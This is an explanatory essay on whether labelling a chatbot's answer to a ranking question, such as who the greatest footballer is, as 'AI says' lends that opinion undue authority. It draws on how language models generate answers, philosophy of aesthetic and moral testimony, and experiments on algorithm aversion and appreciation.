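# How attribution to an AI model gives its opinions authority in public discourse

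## What it means to treat a chatbot's opinion as a verdict

Chatbots answer questions of opinion as readily as questions of fact, and people often pass the answers on. Someone asks ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok who the greatest footballer of all time is, or which side has the better argument, and a post or headline repeats the reply after the words "AI says". Attribution means telling an audience that a statement comes from a given source, in this case an AI model. Whether this gives an opinion more weight is partly a question for experiments and partly an old philosophical question about taking other people's word. The effect would be a form of deference, in which a person's judgment moves towards a source's because of who or what the source is, beyond any reasons the source gives.

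Verdict framing presents a model's answer to an open question as a ruling that settles it. For example, a user asks a chatbot "Who is the greatest footballer of all time?" and it replies with two paragraphs that pick Lionel Messi, citing his goals and the length of his career. A careful report would say that one chatbot, on one occasion, gave that answer and those reasons in response to that wording. Readers could then see that another product, another phrasing or another try might have produced a different answer. Reporting it as "AI says Messi is the greatest ever" leaves out the reasons and the circumstances, and implies that a single speaker called "AI" has one settled view.

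The question is open because it asks for the best without saying what "best" means. Questions that ask for a best, a worst or an order without setting the criteria are ranking questions. "How many goals did Messi score for Barcelona?" has a correct answer, so a chatbot's answer to it can be factually wrong.

### How a model arrives at a name

A chatbot's answers come from a language model, a system trained to continue text. Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of books, news, encyclopedias and forum threads. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be only part of a word), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word the writer used slightly more probable. People have written a great deal about who the greatest footballer is. After enough training on this writing, the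 model assigns high probabilities to a handful of names as the next words in a sentence like "The greatest footballer of all time is", roughly because writers often use those names in such sentences.

In later training, human raters compare answers and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers of the favoured kind more probable. The model will therefore tend to give a polite survey of the candidates if raters like that, or to name somebody if they like a straight answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) write in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that people talk because they have something to communicate, while a model's wording follows closeness of meaning and learned patterns of good responses. How far models understand what they write is contested, but the footballer example doesn't depend on the answer. Developers also train models on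 tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, where a wrong answer earns no reward. The question of who is the greatest footballer has no answer key, so the model's response is shaped by its training text and the raters' preferences.

Suppose that, when the next word should be a name, the model gives Messi 60%, Pelé 30% and Maradona 10% (the figures are invented). The software then usually picks at random in those proportions, so ten users who ask the same question might well see two or three different names. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier names. At half the standard temperature, the software in effect squares each probability and rescales the results, which gives Messi 78%, Pelé 20% and Maradona 2%. At temperature zero, it picks Messi every time. A model that returns the same name on every try may therefore give that name only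 a modest lead in probability. The 60% also describes how the text is likely to continue, not how likely Messi is to be the greatest. Many current models also generate intermediate text before the answer, and as Lack and colleagues explain, the final answer depends on that text, so an early focus on trophies or dribbling can decide which name appears several paragraphs later.

All the text the model is given shifts these probabilities, including the user's wording, the earlier conversation, company instructions that the user never sees, and any web pages the chatbot has just fetched. "Who was the most gifted footballer ever?" and "Who had the greatest career?" favour different kinds of player. "Answer with one name only" removes the caveats that a longer reply might have included. Audits of real chatbot rankings can show how large these shifts are in practice.

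### The criteria inside a ranking

Even a model that never varied would have a problem with the question itself, and a small example shows it. Three players have scores out of ten for their peak, meaning how good they were at their best, and for longevity, meaning how long they stayed good. Player A scores 9 for peak and 5 for longevity. B scores 6 and 9. C scores 7.5 on both. To get one number for each player, somebody has to decide how much peak matters. Call that weight *w*, a number between 0 and 1, and let longevity take the remainder, 1 − *w*. Then:

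- A's total is 9*w* + 5(1 − *w*), or 5 + 4*w*
- B's total is 6*w* + 9(1 − *w*), or 9 − 3*w*
- C's total is 7.5 whatever the weight

B's total falls to 7.5 at *w* = 0.5, and A's total rises to 7.5 at *w* = 0.625. So B leads when *w* is below 0.5, C leads between 0.5 and 0.625, and A leads above 0.625.

| Weight on peak | A | B | C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 6.60 | 7.80 | 7.50 | B |
| 0.55 | 7.20 | 7.35 | 7.50 | C |
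| 0.70 | 7.80 | 6.90 | 7.50 | A |

Each of the three players can be "the greatest" without anyone disputing a fact about them. A small change in the scores can also change the result. If C's longevity score were half a point lower, the three would tie at *w* = 4/7, about 0.57, and C would not lead at any value of *w*. Somebody also had to choose peak and longevity as the measures and leave out trophies, influence on the game and the strength of the opposition.

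Some rankings are still worse than others. A player D who scored 5 for peak and 4 for longevity would be behind A, B and C on both measures, so no weighting would put D first. If a chatbot ranked D first, anyone who accepts the scores and the two measures would consider that a mistake. Ranking questions tend to have many wrong answers and several defensible ones.

A model doesn't have to calculate totals like these to name one player, but its answer still favours some criteria over others, whether or not the text mentions them. The headline version gives only the player's name and omits how the criteria were weighted.

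### Record, reasons and status

People may follow a source for its record, its reasons or its status. A weather forecaster deserves some trust if it rains on about seven in ten of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain, even if she never explains a forecast. If a friend argues that Pelé's goals in friendlies should not count, a listener can weigh the argument regardless of who made it. People who go by status follow a title, a reputation or a brand without knowing the record or weighing the reasons. Someone who writes "AI says" could be appealing to any of these, and readers can't tell which from the phrase alone.

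In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a lay person can choose between experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side makes, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past record. A medical licence is at least evidence that its holder passed an examination, even though credentials can look like mere status.

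Philosophers say a source has epistemic authority on a subject when it is worth believing on that subject. Lack and colleagues borrow one account from Linda Zagzebski, in which a source has this authority for you if you can reasonably judge that it would reach a more accurate conclusion than you would on your own. The stricter "pre-emption thesis" adds that an authority's word replaces your own weighing of the evidence, whereas ordinary testimony is only one more piece of evidence to weigh. Patients often treat a doctor's advice this way, with good reason. Because a verdict ends the weighing of evidence, presenting a chatbot's opinion as one encourages people to treat it the same way.

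It is hard to find out whether a chatbot deserves trust. Lack and colleagues imagine a washing machine with an AI feature that predicts when the cycle will end and always guesses too early. Its owner soon learns how far to trust the predictions, because she can see when the cycle actually ends. People can also check a chatbot's factual claims, but few do. According to research the paper cites, fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to the source to verify it. When a chatbot names the greatest footballer, no source or later event can show that it was right, so its past answers to such questions can't show how reliable it is.

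Perhaps a good record on one subject is a reason to trust someone on another. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) suggests, half in jest, choosing economists by their views on archaeology. Investors would take advice from those who believed that people had settled the Americas before the Clovis culture when that was still a fringe view, since it now looks likely to be true. If skill at sorting good claims from bad is general, a record on settled questions should count for something on unsettled ones. This is probably the best case for giving a chatbot's opinions some weight, because models do have records on checkable tasks, and often very good ones. Lack and colleagues, however, see a fallacy of composition when users generalise this way from a system's narrow task performance to much broader competence.

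The example of the three players suggests how far a record of strong reasoning can support an opinion. A strong reasoner, human or machine, should be better than most at finding the facts about A, B and C, noticing that D is out of the running, and working out which weights favour whom, all of which is helpful. Choosing the weights for somebody else is a different task, and a record in mathematics is no evidence of being good at it, since it isn't clear what being good at it would mean.

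That leaves only status to judge by, which is a poor substitute for a track record. A Project Syndicate commentary on media pundits describes the hopeful view that competition for airtime weeds out people with bad records. Sceptics reply that the media cater to popular prejudice, so fame may even go with a worse record. AI has had a flattering name since the 1950s, when, by Lack and colleagues' account, John McCarthy pushed the term "artificial intelligence" for its marketing appeal. They say the name encouraged lay people to liken the computer to their own minds.

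### Taste at second hand

Philosophers argued about whose opinion counts in matters of taste long before chatbots existed. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume argued that people drop the proverb that there is no disputing about tastes when two works differ enough in quality. According to the proverb's reasoning, a judgment about the world can be false, but a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand people with different feelings about a poem are all correct. Yet he thought anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton would sound as absurd as someone who called a molehill as high as Tenerife.

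For closer cases, Hume turned to qualified judges. A true judge has good sense, delicacy of perception, practice in the art and wide experience of comparing works, and is free of prejudice. Such people are rare, and Hume wrote that their "joint verdict" is the true standard of taste. He illustrated delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a hogshead and approve of it, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The company laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Questions of taste usually lack an outcome like this that shows who was right. Hume noted that if the barrel had stayed full, the two men would have tasted just as well but had a much harder time proving it.

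The next problem is how to tell a true judge from a pretender, a question Hume called "embarrassing". He answered that it is at least a question of fact, which people can argue out like any other, and that time helps. Homer pleased readers in Athens, and two thousand years later he still pleased them in Paris and London.

A language model's training text contains a great deal of criticism, but it mixes the few critics whose joint verdict Hume took as the standard of taste with everyone else who wrote down an opinion. Hume also thought that no standard could settle disagreements arising from blameless differences of temperament, age or country. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. One person has a sharp eye for blemishes, and another "pardons twenty absurdities and defects for one elevated or pathetic stroke". These two people are close to disagreeing about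 how much weight to give a work's best moments. Hume's judges could dismiss a poor judgment, but they would have no authority to settle a disagreement of this kind.

Other philosophers have doubted that even a perfect judge could pass a judgment of taste on to someone else. Kant wrote that a hundred people praising a poem will not force a man who does not find it beautiful to agree. In 1980 Richard Wollheim stated the best-known version of this idea, the acquaintance principle, which holds that judgments of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of their objects and do not pass from one person to another "except within very narrow limits". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) calls those who reject such second-hand judgments pessimists and their opponents optimists. They disagree about pure testimony, which means believing a claim because someone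 makes it, independently of any evidence they offer.

Some pessimists hold that we cannot know something is beautiful just because a critic says so. Others accept that we can, but think there is still something wrong with relying on that knowledge. C. Thi Nguyen thinks the point of engaging with art is more to form judgments than to get them right, so deferring to someone else is like a marathon runner taking a taxi to the finish line. The comparison also fits arguments about footballers, which many people enjoy for their own sake and would be sorry to see settled.

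Optimists reply that a good photograph seems to be enough for some judgments about a painting, so the acquaintance principle needs at least loosening, and that some conceptual art may not fit it at all. Sauchelli argues in *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* that these counterexamples fail. Malcolm Budd points out that a person can understand "that is green" without having seen that particular shade, and he sees no reason why "that is beautiful" should demand more. Jon Robson, whose book is reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Aesthetic Testimony*, goes furthest, denying that testimony about beauty is worse than either testimony about other things or looking for oneself.

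For chatbots, the strongest argument is Rebecca Wallbank's, which needs no special rule about beauty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that listeners cannot test how reliable a critic is. If you enjoy a film that a critic praised, you have learned that the critic's taste resembles yours, which is no evidence that either of you has good taste. A person with poor taste will tend to pick advisers who share it, and their agreement will seem to confirm the choice. A user who trusts a chatbot's opinions because it agreed with her about her favourite player is in the same position.

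### Morals at second hand

Wollheim thought moral judgments, unlike aesthetic ones, could be passed from one person to another, but some philosophers doubt this too. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) asks whether someone who wonders if eating meat is permissible may simply ask a friend, trust the answer and act on it. Nobody objects to trusting the friend on whether animals can suffer, or to taking moral advice and assessing it critically. The puzzle is why it seems odd to accept "it is wrong to eat animals" without being given reasons, if a trustworthy person's word can give you moral knowledge.

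Hills's own answer is that there is more to want than knowledge. She holds that people with moral understanding grasp why a claim is true, which means they can follow an explanation, put it in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in a similar case. These abilities take practice, and people don't acquire them just by hearing the conclusion. Moral understanding also affects what an action is worth. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

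Karen Jones offers a counterexample. Peter sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it, while the women around him are good at recognising it. When they call a man sexist and Peter cannot see why, he ought to take their word. Hills accepts that people with poor judgment may do better to trust someone else, but claims that this typically falls short of the ideal. Philosophy, et cetera's *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) argues that relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being bad at all, and that it does not follow that people would do better to disregard a reliable source. Fileva's *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (2023) argues that the main pessimist accounts all fail, including the one based on understanding, but that a moderate pessimism survives on other grounds.

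Paulina Sliwa defends moral testimony in general, but her reply also provides the strongest reason not to treat "AI says" as a verdict. As Hills presents it, Sliwa's view is that much of the oddness of relying on moral testimony comes from disagreement rather than from anything specific to morality. Whether eating meat is wrong is heatedly disputed, and nobody should expect to find a reliable testifier on a heavily disputed question of any kind. Her defence therefore doesn't support relying on a chatbot's answers to the disputed questions people most like to ask it.

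A chatbot that lays out considerations and responds to follow-up questions is giving something close to the advice that Hills finds unobjectionable. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* goes further and argues that cooperative testimony, unlike deferential testimony, can be a source of moral understanding. But a headline that reports the chatbot's answer leaves out the reasons, so the public receives pure testimony even if the user who asked the question got something better.

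### The machine heuristic

The discussion so far concerns when people should follow a source. The psychological explanation researchers most often give for why people might follow a machine in particular is the machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that machines are accurate and impartial, which people apply without checking the case at hand. The concept comes mainly from S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Pennsylvania State University, who set it out in *The MAIN Model*, a 2008 chapter on how people judge the credibility of digital media.

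In an experiment by Sundar and Clifford Nass, participants read identical online news stories and were told that news editors, the computer, other users or they themselves had chosen them. They rated the stories higher in quality when they thought the computer had chosen them than when they thought editors had. According to *The MAIN Model*, this is probably because people assume a machine selects objectively and without ideological bias. But participants liked the stories best when other users had supposedly picked them, which Sundar attributed to a bandwagon heuristic, the assumption that a story is probably good if others think it is. The computer in this experiment only chose stories and offered no opinion of its own.

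Sundar also expected an interface that looks like a machine to trigger the heuristic, and human features to weaken it by suggesting a social partner. Chatbots have both kinds of cue, since they converse like a person but are labeled as machines. A headline that begins "AI says" keeps the label without the conversation, so on Sundar's account it should seem more machine-like than the chatbot itself.

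Not everyone believes in the heuristic. In *Machine Heuristic* (2019), Sundar and Jinyoung Kim had 160 people make airline reservations with either a machine agent or a human one, and those dealing with the machine were more likely to reveal their credit card details. But Sundar told Penn State's news service that the type of agent made no difference among people who did not believe in the heuristic. Yang and Sundar later built a seven-item scale in *Machine heuristic* (2024) to measure how strongly a person believes in it, using three surveys with 1,129 participants in all. The descriptions of machines that fed into the measure included "rigid" and "superfluous" as well as "expert", "efficient" and "fair".

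In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar (2022) studied users' assumptions about machines in content moderation, the removal of posts that break a platform's rules. Some users assumed that machines are more accurate and precise than people, while others assumed that machines cannot make nuanced subjective judgments. People who distrusted other humans leaned towards the favourable view. Fear of AI, political ideology and how heavily a person used technology also helped predict which view they applied.

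When a chatbot names "the greatest footballer", someone who thinks the answer can be calculated from statistics has a reason to prefer the machine's opinion, because it supports no club, while someone who thinks it is a matter of taste has a reason to discount it. The machine heuristic alone therefore does not predict whether attributing an opinion to AI will make it more or less credible. Experiments have found that people sometimes prefer advice from algorithms (algorithm appreciation) and sometimes discount it (algorithm aversion).

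## Experiments on advice said to come from an algorithm

Most experiments on algorithmic advice use numbers, because researchers can measure how far advice moves a number. Each participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

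If someone first guesses 40, hears that an adviser's estimate is 60 and settles on 52, she has moved 12 of the 20 points, so she gave the advice a weight of 0.6. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. Some people overshoot the advice or move away from it, and researchers often reset these people's weights to 1 or 0 respectively. A group average of 0.3 could mean that everybody moved 30% of the way, or that three people in ten adopted the advice and seven ignored it.

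Questions with a right answer also have a benchmark for how much weight advice deserves. Suppose you and the adviser are unbiased and equally accurate, with independent errors that each have a variance (average squared error) of 1. If you put weight *w* on the advice, the variance of your final estimate is (1 − *w*)² + *w*². This is 1 if you ignore the advice and falls to its minimum of 0.5 at *w* = 0.5, so the best strategy is to average the two estimates. At *w* = 0.3 the variance is 0.58, which is still 84% of the maximum possible reduction.

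People tend to move too little towards the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. They moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. In the example above, a person would end at 46.4 with the low-quality description and 49.6 with the high-quality one. The ready availability of AI advice does not seem to have changed this tendency, judging by research described in the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026).

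The formula also works for ranking questions. A researcher could ask people to rate Messi's claim to be the greatest footballer from 0 to 100, show them a chatbot's rating, and ask again. But nobody knows Messi's true score, so the researcher couldn't tell whether a weight of 0.6 on the chatbot's rating was too high or too low.

### What happens after an algorithm makes a mistake

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies. In the first, 361 people played the part of business school admissions officers. They used information from real former students' applications, such as test scores and work experience, to predict each student's percentile in the class. The percentile was based on a combination of grades, classmates' respect and career success. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

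The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group saw how 15 of the model's predictions turned out, another made 15 predictions and saw how those turned out, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten more students. They earned a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

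The model predicted the students' results better than the participants did. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the results, compared with 0.16 for the participants' predictions, and choosing it would have earned people $1.78 on average instead of $1.38. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same thing happened when 354 other people chose between the model's predictions and another person's. It also happened in two online experiments, with 410 and 1,036 people, where the task was to rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Participants' errors on that task were nearly twice as large as the model's.

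Most people who saw both sets of predictions (83%) saw the model do better. Even they were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller airline experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

The confidence ratings suggest that people held the model to a stricter standard than themselves. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen neither the model's results nor their own, and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Confidence in their own predictions averaged 2.70 in the first group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own results. That second difference could be due to chance, even though people's own mistakes were larger than the model's.

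Inflated expectations may partly explain why people bet on the model less often after watching it make predictions. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when its actual rate was 6. But they also overestimated themselves, expecting about 17 when the actual figure was about 2. Among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, 63% of those who hadn't watched it bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes, which would make the model's errors seem more likely to recur than their own.

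People never see a chatbot's answer to a ranking question proved wrong, because no result ever comes in. But they do catch chatbots in factual errors, and someone who has seen one invent a player's goal tally may well trust its opinions less afterwards. The experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues can't show whether errors on one task reduce trust on another, because their model made its mistakes on the same task that people were betting on.

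### Advice from an algorithm with no visible record

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that participants in the 2015 paper either preferred the model or were indifferent before they saw it perform, although the paper is often cited as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. Their own experiments looked at the stage before people see an adviser perform, when they know little about it beyond what it is.

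In the main experiments, everyone received the same numerical advice, which was the average of earlier participants' estimates, and only the description of its source varied. Since averaging is a simple algorithm, the researchers could truthfully say that the advice came from other people or from an algorithm.

In the first experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. The advice was 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. In the second, they saw the past chart positions of ten songs and forecast where each would place on that week's Billboard Hot 100. In the third, they read a description of a man called Mike or a woman called Julia, looked at a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive and funny Mike or Julia would find that person and how much they would enjoy dinner together. Participants gave more weight to the "algorithm" each time, and did so again in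 two later experiments:

| Task | Participants | Weight, human source | Weight, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Song chart positions | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Weight from a photograph, university sample | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Visual estimate, source of the advice explained | 671 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

In the last of these, the human advice came from one person drawn at random from 314, and the algorithm's advice drew on all 314. The algorithm therefore deserved more weight. An average of *n* independent, equally good estimates has 1/*n* the variance of a single estimate, so the best weight for it is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is practically 1 for 314 people. People gave it 0.34. They trusted the algorithm more than the person but made worse use of its advice, falling 0.66 short of the ideal weight for the algorithm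 and 0.26 short for the person. In the first three experiments, both descriptions referred to the same average of many people's estimates, so the extra weight for the "algorithm" had no such justification and is fairly clean evidence of deference to a name.

In the romantic attraction experiment, people gave the algorithm's advice about 11 percentage points more weight than human advice. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 academics in the field to predict the result, the academics expected human advice to get about 14 points more weight.

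When 52 people could choose their adviser for the photograph task, 39 still picked the algorithm over another participant. The preference was weaker when the alternative was people's own judgment. When the researchers reused the airline task from the 2015 paper, 88% of people would rather stake their bonus on the algorithm than on another participant, but only 66% preferred it to themselves. The researchers suspect that some of what earlier studies called aversion to algorithms was people's overconfidence in their own opinions.

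Expertise made a larger difference. The final experiment compared 301 online participants with 70 professionals who worked in US national security. Both groups guessed the weight in the photograph and estimated the probability of three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, Britain invoking Article 50 to leave the European Union before July 2017, and sanctions following a cyber attack before a deadline. The online participants gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, and their forecasts were less accurate than the online participants' when the advice came from the algorithm. The accuracy result rests on only three forecasts, and the advice was poor on one of them, since it put the chance of sanctions at 12% and they were imposed before the deadline.

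The song and dating tasks required forecasts rather than judgments of taste, although the researchers chose them because they seemed more subjective than guessing a weight. A forecast of a song's chart position can be checked against the next chart. Someone can get it exactly right while thinking the song is terrible, so forecasting is different from judging which song is best. In the older research on personal taste that Logg and colleagues review, people showed the opposite preference, relying on friends over recommendation software for books, films and jokes. In another study they cite, which is closer to a dispute, people agreed more with an argument about a logic problem if they thought an "expert system" had produced it than if they thought a person had. A follow-up found that this preference persisted after people saw the system make mistakes.

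The participants' idea of an algorithm also matters. When the researchers asked 226 people for a definition, 42% described mathematics, an equation or a calculation, and another 26% described a step-by-step procedure. If that was what the participants had in mind, they were deferring to something like a calculator, which doesn't work the way a chatbot does when it gives an opinion, such as naming a favourite footballer.

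### Objective and subjective tasks

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, studied the question of taste in six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. They call a task objective if it involves quantifiable, measurable facts, and subjective if it is open to interpretation and depends more on opinion or intuition. People rated algorithms above expert humans at analysing data and giving directions, but below them at hiring employees and recommending romantic partners. People were also less willing to rely on algorithms when a bad result would have serious consequences.

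One experiment used four Facebook advertisements offering dating or financial advice from either a person or an algorithm. For dating, 2.1% of people clicked on the human version and 0.5% on the algorithmic one. For finance, the figures were 1.8% and 1.6%, which the researchers treat as equal.

Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) describes a second test, which tried to change how people saw the task. It used two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. One offered the advice, while the other added that studies show objective, quantifiable data are the best way to choose whom to date. More people clicked on the second. A click shows curiosity about a service, not a change of mind, and Facebook's software helps decide who sees which advertisement, so the audiences may have differed. Even so, the result suggests that describing dating as measurable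 was enough to raise interest in the algorithm's advice, without any change in the task itself.

The same thing could happen with a ranking. A claim that AI "analysed the data" to find the greatest footballer makes the answer to an open question sound like a measurement, although a person or the model still had to decide how to weigh a player's peak against his longevity.

Other experiments have tried to make people more willing to use algorithms. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 of them, with 89 effect sizes, and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55. They count describing the task in more objective terms and telling people how many others found the algorithm useful among the most promising approaches. Researchers in this area treat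 aversion to algorithms as a mistake to correct, which is reasonable when the algorithm forecasts better than people do. On a ranking question, the same techniques would increase deference without making anyone more accurate.

Castelo and colleagues found that people were also less averse to algorithms after reading that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. They asked people to rely on an algorithm's prediction of a stock index, and told some that share prices follow objective indicators and others that feelings and intuition drive them. Reliance was 0.41 on the researchers' scale with the objective description and 0.22 with the subjective one. Among participants who had first read about the algorithms' abilities, the figures were 0.40 and 0.36. Anyone who has asked a chatbot for a poem has now seen such abilities firsthand, so aversion on subjective questions may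 be weaker than these 2019 experiments suggest. But Peng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism*, found that aversion among tourists grew when the AI was highly human-like or had a body.

More recent evidence also casts some doubt on the distinction between objective and subjective tasks. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen that found little aversion for either finance or dating. In Antoniou's own preregistered experiment, participants saw five answers to economic questions, some objective and some subjective, and judged whether each was correct. The answers supposedly came from human economists or from AI chatbots. Participants did not systematically favour the humans, though a null result from one experiment can't rule out a small effect.

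Antoniou's paper also contains a model that helps explain why the source should matter more on some questions than on others. A reader starts with an expectation about the quality of answers from a given source, then gets a noisy impression of quality from the answer itself. If *p* is the precision of the expectation and *s* is the precision of the impression, where precision means 1 divided by the variance, the standard rule for combining them is:

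expected quality = (*p* × expectation + *s* × impression) / (*p* + *s*)

A reader approves of an answer if their estimate of its quality exceeds a threshold, which is higher for a source they dislike. Readers can therefore be averse to a machine's answers either because they think machines are less able or because they dislike machines.

Suppose a reader expects an answer worth 7 out of 10 from an economist and 6 from a chatbot, and the answer itself looks like an 8. If the answer is easy to check, *s* might be nine times *p*, and the reader would rate it 7.9 from the economist and 7.8 from the chatbot, so the name hardly matters. If the question is subjective and *s* equals *p*, the ratings are 7.5 and 7. If the reader sees only a conclusion, with no reasons to assess, *s* is zero and the full one-point gap remains.

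The model therefore predicts that a bare "AI says" will move opinion more than the full answer would, with the direction depending on what the reader already thinks of AI. It also assumes that every answer has a true quality that the reader is trying to detect, which is doubtful when the question is who the greatest footballer is.

### Capability and the need for personal treatment

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to reconcile earlier conflicting results. It proposes that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and don't think the task calls for personalization, meaning attention to an individual's circumstances.

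The researchers had coders rate the contexts in these studies on both dimensions. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) in contexts where both conditions held, and preferred humans by 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63) in the rest. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating of the AI is higher than about 61% of the ratings of the human in the first group of contexts, and the average rating of the human is higher than about 69% of the ratings of the AI in the second.

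MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting. They are reluctant to use it for recommending films or diagnosing skin cancer, even though AI does both well, because they want somebody to take account of their own tastes or body. They also prefer a human to run experiments with human participants, which needs little personal treatment, because they don't think AI is good at it. In MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), Jackson Lu, one of the meta-analysis's eight co-authors, attributes the demand for personal treatment to people's desire to see themselves as unique.

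The earlier experiments fit this scheme fairly well. Guessing a stranger's weight needs no knowledge of the person asking, and people assume a machine can do it. Watching a model fail lowers its perceived capability, which removes one of the two conditions. Dating advice is very personal, so it doesn't meet the other condition. This would also explain why people gave an algorithm extra weight when predicting Julia's feelings about a stranger but avoided advertisements for algorithmic help with their own dating.

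Part of the result is almost a truism, since people can be expected to prefer AI for tasks at which others rate it as more capable. The personalization condition is more informative. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports that, with eight outliers removed, people still favoured humans by 0.43 in contexts where AI seemed more capable but the task seemed personal. Results also varied widely in the contexts that favoured AI, where the 80% prediction interval, an estimate of where a new study's true effect would fall, ran from a human advantage of 0.14 to an AI advantage of 0.67.

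The supplement also tests an explanation similar to that of Castelo and colleagues. Thirteen coders rated how much logical reasoning and emotion each context involved, but neither rating identified where people would prefer AI. For tasks that needed a lot of reasoning and little personalization, people slightly preferred humans on average, by 0.20.

Naming the greatest footballer is arguably most like the tasks that involve little reasoning and little personalization. For those tasks, the average was 0.08 in favour of AI, with an interval from 0.25 in favour of humans to 0.41 in favour of AI. That estimate comes from only 12 samples and is compatible with either deference to AI or aversion to it.

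### Bystanders and people in a dispute

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates people who must decide whether to follow advice from bystanders who only evaluate it. Someone who reads that AI has picked Messi is more like a bystander, since they don't have to act on the pick. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, while bystanders showed no significant preference. The preference for humans also weakened when the decision felt psychologically distant, for example because it had little personal relevance.

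Most people who see a public ranking are bystanders in this sense. On that evidence, attributing an opinion to AI would neither help nor hurt it on average. But an average effect of zero can still come from groups that react in opposite ways, and people can judge AI advice to be as good as a human's without changing their minds because of it.

*Algorithm Aversion in Joint Decision-Making* (Ulqinaku, Cakanlar and Sarial Abi, 2025) reports five studies of how people choose between human and algorithmic recommenders, either alone or with someone else. People were less averse to the algorithm when they were deciding jointly, which the researchers attribute to a stronger wish for neutrality. They were more likely to use the algorithm when the partners had different goals, which is when each would have most reason to suspect a human adviser of siding with the other.

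A couple who can't agree on a holiday might accept an algorithm's suggestion, even if it is no better than a friend's, because neither of them has to give in to the other's friend. People who think this way value the algorithm as a way to end a disagreement, much as they might value a coin toss, and don't necessarily believe it knows more than they do.

An argument about footballers only partly resembles the couple's decision. The couple have to agree on where to go, but fans don't have to settle their argument. The couple also choose their adviser together before they know its answer. In an online argument, one person can ask the chatbot privately, reword the question until they like the answer, and post only that answer. Their opponent then has good reason to doubt that the answer is neutral, even if the chatbot is.

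### Applying the results to public rankings

These findings give conflicting predictions about how attribution affects ranking questions. Such questions are subjective, which predicts aversion. But they also need little personalization, since the greatest footballer is supposed to be the same for everyone, and they often arise in disputes where people would welcome a neutral party. Both of these features predict deference.

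Whether people accept an algorithm's answer probably often depends on how capable they think it is, which depends on whether they see the question as one of statistics or of taste. The dating advertisement suggests that whoever presents the answer can influence how people see the question. Moral rankings may be harder to present as a matter of statistics. Antoniou cites research by Gogoll and Uhl in which people were reluctant to delegate moral decisions to a machine, so "AI says this was the most unjust war" might meet more resistance than "AI says this was the most expensive transfer mistake".

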